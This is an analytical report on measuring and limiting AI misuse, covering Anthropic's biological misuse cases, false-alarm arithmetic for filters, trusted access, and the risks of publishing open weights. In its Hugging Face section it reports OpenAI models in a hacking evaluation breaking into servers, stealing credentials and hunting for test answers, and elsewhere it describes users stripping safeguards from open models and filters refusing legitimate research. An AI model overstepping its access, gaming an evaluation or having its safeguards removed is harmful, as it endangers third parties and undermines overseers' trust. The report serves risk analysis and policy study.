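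The way the accounts were chosen may have weakened the correlation. If investigators notice skilled users for almost anything they do, but notice unskilled users only when they do something alarming, skill will seem to matter less among banned users than it does among all attackers. The most skilled may also avoid detection. Guru and colleagues have no earlier correlation to compare with theirs, so the claim that skill used to be a better guide depends on investigators' experience. If the investigators are right, the need for training no longer limits the number of capable attackers as much as it did.

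### Five biological cases and a 30-day search

The biological part of Anthropic's September report describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. The people involved were all working scientists, and Anthropic said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In one case, a filter blocked scientists' request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could help people make vaccines or weapons. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research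 into a weapon.

A bird flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. The filters did not stop the other three projects. In one of them, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, for research whose stated aim was to weaken a virus. The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines.

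Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. In a table of bans by reason, they would appear as location violations, so a reader looking for biological misuse would miss them.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. But *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN article (McPhillips, 2026), described all 35 as having "potentially concerning activity".

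Anthropic does not claim that any of the 35 projects was weapons work, so the figure is not a rate of weapons work. If "most" of them, meaning at least 18, lacked notable dual-use potential, no more than 17 had it, and a vaccine project can have it too. A rate also needs a denominator, and nobody has published how many scientists at these institutions use Claude or how many projects the search missed. Anthropic chose the institutions because it already distrusted them, so the result can't be applied to other users. Multiplying 35 by twelve would not give a yearly total, because a three-year project could turn up in every monthly search.

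*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also reports Anthropic's own, narrower conclusion. The company took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states want its models for dual-use work and get around its rules to use them. A handful of genuine cases is enough to support that, whatever the rate. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was about to help someone carry out a biological attack.

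### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. According to Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country had an active programme. Outsiders cannot look up any of this because Anthropic decided to protect the scientists' identities.

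*Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article from Dnews, reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. Researchers often study mutations that already occur in nature to learn how a virus causes disease. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, had seen only examples that scientists could have achieved without AI, though he thought that AI puts such methods within reach of more people. By contrast, the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, who had read the report before its release, went well beyond what Anthropic wrote when he told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

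Wain-Hobson, who sides with those who are worried, objects that the sceptics ignore the scientists' efforts to hide who they were, which he finds strange for people doing basic research. But a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide his location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. Concealment is strong evidence of bad intent only if people with good intentions seldom need it, and here they would need it just as often. It is harder to explain this way why one scientist kept descriptions vague in progress reports to a national programme, although researchers also keep unpublished work from rivals.

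Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a complaint on social media that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". This is largely true for the public, but governments and other AI companies received some of the findings and may be able to check them. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic does benefit from looking vigilant, but some of what it disclosed is embarrassing. Its filter let three of the five projects through, and the operator behind the blocked grant application returned within days of being banned. A company inventing a success story would probably have left those details out, so the cases are fairly credible, though their interpretation is much less certain.

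### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an excellent filter for people who want to build weapons would mostly flag innocent users, because so few users are malicious. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 malicious users and 999,999 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

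The general formula, with p as the share of users who are malicious, is:

**share of flags that are correct = (p × share caught) ÷ (p × share caught + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)**

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share caught.

| Filter | Innocent people flagged | Malicious people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 1% false alarms | 999,999 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
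| Catches 100%, with 1% false alarms | 999,999 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catches 99%, with 0.01% false alarms | 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent filters like the one in the top row | 10,000 | 98 | 1 in 100 |
| Three such filters | 100 | 97 | about 1 in 2 |

The last two rows are too optimistic in practice, because filters that read the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes. A virologist who sets off one will probably set off the next. A second check helps most when it uses different information, such as where the person works.

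The number of flags is also nearly useless as a measure of misuse. Total flags would rise by about 0.01% if the number of malicious users doubled to 200, but by 10% if the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. A company that reported more flags would most likely have changed its filter or gained users.

The 1% is a rate per person. If instead each innocent message had an independent 1% chance of setting off the filter, 63% of innocent users would set it off at least once in 100 messages.

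A filter whose flags are nearly always wrong can still be worth having if it only refuses to answer. If a mistaken refusal causes the user $1 worth of trouble, the filter costs about $10,000 for each malicious person it flags, which is cheap if it prevents even a small attack. If the company closed accounts instead, and each mistake cost the user $1,000, the cost would be about $10 million per malicious person. That might be justified to prevent an epidemic, but not to prevent ordinary fraud. Reporting a million innocent people to the police would be indefensible for almost any purpose. Serious penalties therefore require an investigation first. At ten minutes per flag, a first look at every flag would take about 80 people a year to complete.

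Refusals can also harm legitimate users. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that the safeguards released with Anthropic's Fable 5 model would block questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. Mistaken refusals also fall mainly on the people with the best reasons to ask. Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million users ask about advanced work on viruses, and that 50 of the malicious users are among them. One in 2,000 people in this group would be malicious, 500 times the overall share. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the group's legitimate users, about one flag in 21 would be correct. But legitimate virology looks a lot like dangerous virology, so the error rate could be higher. At 20%, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

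### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a filter can't reliably detect intent in highly technical work, so the filter can't stop the harmful uses while allowing all the beneficial ones. The company wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-access programmes, which let approved people use functions that it blocks for everyone else. It already runs one for cybersecurity, so that network defenders can keep doing work its filters would otherwise restrict.

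Other organisations have made similar proposals. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends that developers of powerful biological AI models verify their users' identities, much as banks do. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher argues that only legitimate scientists should have access to the biological data most useful for misuse.

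Trusted access works mainly by reducing the number of people who can use a capability. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million users gain approval. If they are as likely to be malicious as everyone else, the expected number of malicious approved users is 0.01, compared with 100 among all users. Even if approved users were a hundred times as likely to be malicious, the expected number would be only one. The company can also check an applicant's job instead of his intentions, which nobody can prove are harmless. A virologist, for example, can usually prove that he works in a virology laboratory.

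An identity check alone achieves less. It makes it harder for banned people to return under another name and may deter those who fear being traced, but it doesn't show what someone intends to do. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender was an army scientist with excellent credentials who would probably have qualified for any such programme.

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases might also have qualified if the programme had assessed only their training. Excluding them would require assessing their institutions. Applicants could supply much of the evidence Koblentz asked for that an anonymous account does not reveal, such as their publications and sources of funding. Weber wants to deny access to all researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. A ban on whole countries is simpler to apply, but it would stop ordinary civilian science, which made up most of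 the 35 projects in Anthropic's search. Strict requirements could also shut out students, independent researchers and scientists at little-known universities.

All of this depends on the company controlling access to the model, which it gives up if it publishes the weights. While it keeps control, a trusted-access programme's membership list provides the denominator that the ban figures lack. The company could report how many members it investigated, how many lost access, and why. The figures would still prove little about the rarest kinds of misuse. If 10,000 members went a year without a case, and the company would have noticed one, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 300 per million. That is a thousand times the rate at which Righetti assumed biologists with PhDs would attempt an attack.

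## What changes when a model's weights are published

Account bans, filters and trusted-access programmes all work because the company runs the model on computers it controls. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. Open-weight models reach more people, users can customise them and run them on their own machines, and developers can neither withdraw them nor watch how people use them. Many of the benefits of open weights come from the same properties. A hospital, for example, can use such a model without sending patients' records to another company.

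Evidence that a model is rarely misused usually comes from a closed service. Publishing the weights changes four of the conditions under which the developer observed that low rate.

### Nobody can recall the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI had no way to take those copies back.

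A developer can ask websites to remove the weights, but users can still pass copies to each other. Limiting who receives the weights is also difficult. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later.

A bank can rely on a low rate of card fraud partly because it can correct a mistake within days. Suppose a new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster, and its developer discovers this after two years. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it, the total added chance is about 0.2 percentage points. If the weights are public and remain useful to attackers for twenty years, the total is about 2 percentage points.

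Old weights may not stay useful to attackers for long. Once everyone can download a better model, few attackers have a reason to use the old one, though the better model may be more dangerous. But if developers later keep their best models closed, the old weights could remain the most capable ones available without safeguards.

Developers therefore have to find problems before they publish. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave Z.ai some time to find problems, but it could not repair existing copies if one appeared later. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected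 uses while access is still limited. Even then, people who know that the developer is watching may behave better than they would with their own copy.

### Nobody logs the use

A company's count of banned accounts is a poor measure of misuse, but an open-weight developer doesn't have even that count, and it usually doesn't know how many users it has. Download numbers can't replace a count of users, because an automated system may download the same model hundreds of times and a single copy may serve a million customers.

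Some monitoring is still possible. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people can run an open-weight model on their own computer, on rented general-purpose computers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which model it is running and could look for misuse. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people can use them only through a host.

In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) wants hosts to check customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology. He considers the size of the largest models only a logistical barrier, because someone in a permissive country could host one without safeguards for anybody with an account. Customers with the most to hide would be the most likely to avoid a careful host, so hosts would probably detect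 plenty of spam but very little of the most serious misuse.

Without logs, most of the evidence comes from police and courts. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. They involved at least 11 tools, and he links them to more than 70 deaths. He warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier. The tally also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many plotters used a model on their own computer and left no trace, or how many of the deaths would have happened anyway.

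Publishing a model's weights can distort the misuse counts for closed models too. If 40 of a closed service's 100 malicious users switch to downloaded weights, the company will probably record about 40% fewer cases, even though all 100 are still misusing AI.

### Users can remove the safeguards

Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without those programs.

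Closed models depend heavily on their providers' filters. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested models on both legitimate and risky hacking tasks, and recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models. All but 28 came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model. That count may understate how often the models would refuse on their own, because a model can't refuse a request that a filter has already blocked. Still, a low rate of misuse on a hosted service is weak evidence about the same model without its filters.

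Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a closed model for dangerous help, and its safeguards stop 950 of them. The developer might conclude that about 50 people a year succeed in misusing the model. If it published the weights and the same people removed the safeguards, all 1,000 would get an answer, 20 times as many.

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, said her team had tested several open-weight models and found their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. However, only one person needs to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified version. People already share thousands of text models modified to stop them refusing requests. Attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed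 models, so publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards on others.

Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost every dangerous biology question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

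SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

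The zero applies only to SaferAI's tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, which implies that it blocked some. Blocking some questions matters for people who would give up after a refusal, but much less for a determined attacker, who could remove the safeguards even from a model that refused everything.

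CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so the closed models had been in use for only four to six months. Such a delay reassures antirez, but such a short record of use is evidence only about common kinds of misuse.

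### Later tools can add abilities

Users can train a published model further, connect it to a search engine, or combine it with programs that did not exist when it was released. An evaluation on release day can test the model only with the tools available then.

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much further training it withstands. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this protection weakens as AI agents improve. If an agent can do the engineering, the safeguard still makes tampering more expensive, but the attacker no longer needs much expertise. GovAI makes a similar point about biological models whose developers left dangerous data out of training. Restoring the missing abilities used to take time and experience in computational biology, but coding assistants are reducing the skill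 required.

The number of capable people can therefore grow after the developer has compiled its record, even if nobody publishes another dangerous model.

Defenders will also get better tools over the same years. Programmers may repair more software and scientists may develop new vaccines, so the danger from old weights could fall. But developers have to decide whether to publish before they know if attackers or defenders will improve faster.

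### The marginal-risk framework

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that much of the debate about open weights ignored what people could already do without them. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous microbe may add little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for estimating this added, or marginal, risk and worked through two examples.

| Step | What the analyst does | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
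|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the likely offenders and their resources | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Estimates the danger without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools | People have long used photo editors and simpler AI tools |
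| 3. Existing defences | Describes what already limits the harm | Defenders use similar tools and pay people who report flaws | Websites can remove known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence that open weights add to the danger | No known case of attackers succeeding with open weights | Many real cases, because open weights make the work easy for non-experts |
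| 5. New defences | Asks how easily people could respond | AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws | Difficult, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions | Defenders will keep having better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing models that are already public |
| **Result in 2024** | | **Low** | **Considerable** |

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six had not shown that open weights increased the danger, not that the studies were wrong. The framework also explains some disagreements, because one researcher may be describing how bad a threat is while another describes how much a new model adds to it.

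An analyst can compare publishing a model's weights with a world without AI or with releasing the same model as a closed service. The second comparison requires assessing how well the service's safeguards work, since closed models are not automatically safe.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

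Its fourth step, finding evidence of marginal risk, is harder for rare catastrophes than for common crimes. Evidence of sexual images made without consent accumulated quickly because there were many cases. For an epidemic, the first clear evidence might be the epidemic itself. An analyst who finds no evidence at this step should record the risk as unknown, not low, unless someone has run a test that would probably have revealed it.

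The first example also shows how quickly an answer can go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open weights to automate the search for flaws. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. Their judgement may well have been right about the models of 2024, but a developer could not safely have relied on it two years later.

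### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough public tests of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a new open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker can change the model after downloading it. They instead made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could and tested that.

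OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Playing this role, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while keeping its abilities intact. They also trained it to do as well as possible in hacking contests and, with a web browser, in biology.

They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means a model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats.

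On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on all the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

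The comparisons have errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues gave their own model special training but tested the other open-weight models without it, which exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what an attacker could already build. They also used a version of o3 without its safeguards to estimate what attackers might get by tricking the public version. But attackers could download gpt-oss and modify it freely, while they could use o3 only through a monitored service. Compared with that service, gpt-oss probably added more than the scores suggest.

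Most of the biology tests also used harmless written tasks in place of dangerous work, so they cannot show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

Few developers have done as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluating such models, and most met none. Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, though he appears to have overlooked gpt-oss.

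### Small increments can add up

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025, and other developers soon began comparing their models with gpt-oss. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a new model was no better in chemistry and biology than gpt-oss and two other open models. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared another new model's biological abilities with those of twelve open models, including gpt-oss, and rated the new model's effect on each of four kinds of serious risk as "Limited".

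If every developer compares its new model only with the latest ones, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. If developers agreed never to publish a model that raises the risk by more than 10% over what is already public, the risk would be three times as high after 12 releases at that limit and almost ten times as high after 24. A risk that began at Righetti's estimate of a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic would then reach about 1.5%, which is more than in his AI scenario, even though no single release would have added more than 0.14 percentage points.

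In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel come close to this objection when they call OpenAI's basis for releasing gpt-oss "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

In the example, every release adds something, but many real releases do not. The Code World Model scored no higher than existing models, so by that measure it added nothing. But open-weight models as a group have improved a great deal. In August 2025, the best of them were roughly level with o3 in biology, even after OpenAI's special training. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released much later than o3.

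It still makes sense for a single developer to compare its model with what is already public, because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if an equally dangerous one is available. The difficulty is that every developer can use this comparison to excuse a release, just as Shevlane and Dafoe found that every scientific laboratory could excuse publication by pointing to the others.

Regulators could instead choose a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024, or limit the total risk. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for different baselines, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people often find it hard to agree on one. A fixed limit on total risk would at least make someone notice that the risk had increased, but it would be unfair to whichever developer crossed it, since earlier releases would have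 caused most of the increase. Özcan and colleagues favour common standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, so that the decision would not rest on each developer's own comparison.

### How models answer requests from terrorists

Hadley's article in the July 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel* reports a pilot test of what help AI models would give terrorists. His organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each model received one written question at a time, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick it. Each question stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose, or no purpose.

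About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. The models complied with 17% of questions that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that gave research as the reason. They refused completely in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, so simply counting warnings would make them look safer than they were.

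Outsiders had stripped the safeguards from two of the 27 models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among the unmodified models, closed ones were not consistently safer than open ones. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. SecureBio found a much larger gap in favour of closed models, but it asked only about biology, and Hadley tested only four closed models.

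Hadley's team also checked whether the models added anything to a web search. They ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how the models' answers differed. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. This measures marginal risk better than refusals do, but one such answer was enough to count a model, so the figure doesn't show how often the models gave them.

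Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds because real users can ask again. They are reasonable lower bounds on the chance of getting an answer, but not on the chance of an attack, since nobody in the test tried to act on what a model wrote. In Hong and colleagues' trial, unfiltered models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

Guerra gave the same caution about RAND's study. Her team found that the open-weight models were about as capable as the best closed ones, but she described getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make something that works and use it, and could fail or lose interest at any point. She told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

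She also said that nobody can easily test how much AI would help along the whole path, so researchers rely on snapshots of particular parts. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures, including screening customers who order biological materials and detecting outbreaks early. Most of these would still work against someone using a model with its safeguards removed, because they do not depend on controlling the model.

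Hadley accepts most of the argument that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and reliable tools, but draws the opposite conclusion. A model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap, easy to use and adaptable, and no provider can see it or switch it off. His argument is convincing for tasks such as planning, propaganda and avoiding the police, where a written answer is most of what a terrorist needs. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which are still difficult to make even if the model is simple to use.

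### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer can try to keep dangerous information out of the model by filtering it from the data before training. This builds security through obscurity into the model, and it protects people only as long as the model lacks the information and the user can't supply it. Unlike most obscurity, it remains after the developer publishes the weights.

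O'Brien and colleagues tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered ones knew much less about the subject and did about as well at unrelated tasks. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

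O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material that appeared in the prompt or in search results. Somebody who knows what to look for can therefore get around much of the protection. The filter is most useful against the least skilled users, who may not know what is missing, but in Righetti's baseline, people with PhDs in biology account for about three-quarters of the risk.

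A user can also train the missing knowledge back in if the data are public. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, filtered the sequences of certain viruses out of its training data. GovAI describes a study in which researchers partly restored the missing abilities with further training, and concludes that filtering slows attackers but does not stop them.

A weak filter may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found that gpt-oss was just as good at biology. Removing half the textbooks from a library removes few of its facts, because most facts are in more than one book. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject, which probably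 explains much of the difference in results.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for entire areas of science or engineering. It does little to prevent general behaviour such as writing abusive text. It is also unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to defend software. Filtering may be less effective for larger models, since they might infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

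### AI-generated sexual abuse imagery

Sexual imagery is the clearest case in which people misused open-weight models often and investigators could count the results. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents in which people used open-weight image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Offenders also make sexual images of children, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for this.

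The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, published its first major report on AI in October 2023. It had found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect them.

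Those 2,978 images are 27% of the images the analysts examined and 15% of all they found. Neither figure is a base rate of misuse for image models, because nobody knows how many images people made with the models for other purposes. The rate of misuse per image may well be tiny, but knowing it would not help a victim or a police force.

When the tools are changing, a low count of malicious uses can be poor evidence that offenders lack interest. The IWF's later figures include 13 AI-generated abuse videos for 2024 and 3,440 for 2025. Better detection may explain some of this 265-fold rise, but hardly all of it. Offenders were probably interested in AI video all along, but the tools had not been good enough.

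This kind of misuse became common because the model carries out nearly every step. Offenders need little skill and no laboratory or rare materials, so almost anyone willing to do it can. It is also easier to measure than most misuse because it produces files, which investigators can find even if they never learn who made them or on which computer.

Developers of later models can filter their training data and add safeguards, but people will keep using the old models. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to stop the spread of general image models that run on a phone, but feasible to act against versions adapted for sexual images, and against the websites that distribute them.

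The same pattern might not appear in biology, where most of an attacker's difficult work comes after the model has answered. But when the first image models were published, there was almost no AI-generated abuse imagery because good tools for making it did not yet exist, and the people who published those models could have pointed to that record.

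## Whether to publish weights: estimates of harm and benefit

Anyone deciding whether to publish weights has to balance the added danger against the benefits. The AI industry argued publicly about that balance in July 2026, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch set off an industry campaign to defend open weights.

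### The companies' letter

The campaign began on 24 July with an open letter to American policymakers, which appears online as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day. CBS News later reported more than 70, and by 3 August there were more than 270.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying a leading company for every task. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are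 hard to trace.

The argument about access is convincing, although nobody has measured the benefit well. The argument about transparency relies on a comparison with open-source software that doesn't hold for repairs. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program can offer a patch to every user, and most users want it. If a published model gives dangerous help, someone can train a safer version, but the people who want that help will keep the old one.

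Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computers or host open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain if governments scrutinise open ones. It also notes that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of rules that would entrench the largest companies. OpenAI had nevertheless signed the letter by 27 July, five days after the article appeared.

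### Defenders who needed an open model

An incident that month supports the signatories' argument about defence. Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems and spent a weekend stealing credentials and moving between internal networks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its investigators wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

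SaferAI had criticised GLM-5.2 for refusing none of its hacking tasks, but this made the model useful here. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion. OpenAI explained that it had been testing how well the models could hack, and that they searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. Its technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. No rule about publishing weights would have prevented this attack.

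Defenders may not always need open weights to get around such filters. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence. Membership would have helped during the break-in only if Hugging Face had joined beforehand, and the investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

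This is one incident, reported by a company whose business is distributing open models. Still, it shows a real benefit, and that defenders can benefit from a model several months behind the best closed ones, which matters for proposals to delay publication.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei did not sign the letter. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks publishing weights hardly affects that risk. His second fear is misuse, and he thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the people planning attacks are unlikely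 to be legitimate American businesses.

He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to undergo safety testing before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. Shevlane and Dafoe described the same difference between software and biology, and the Hugging Face incident is not evidence against it.

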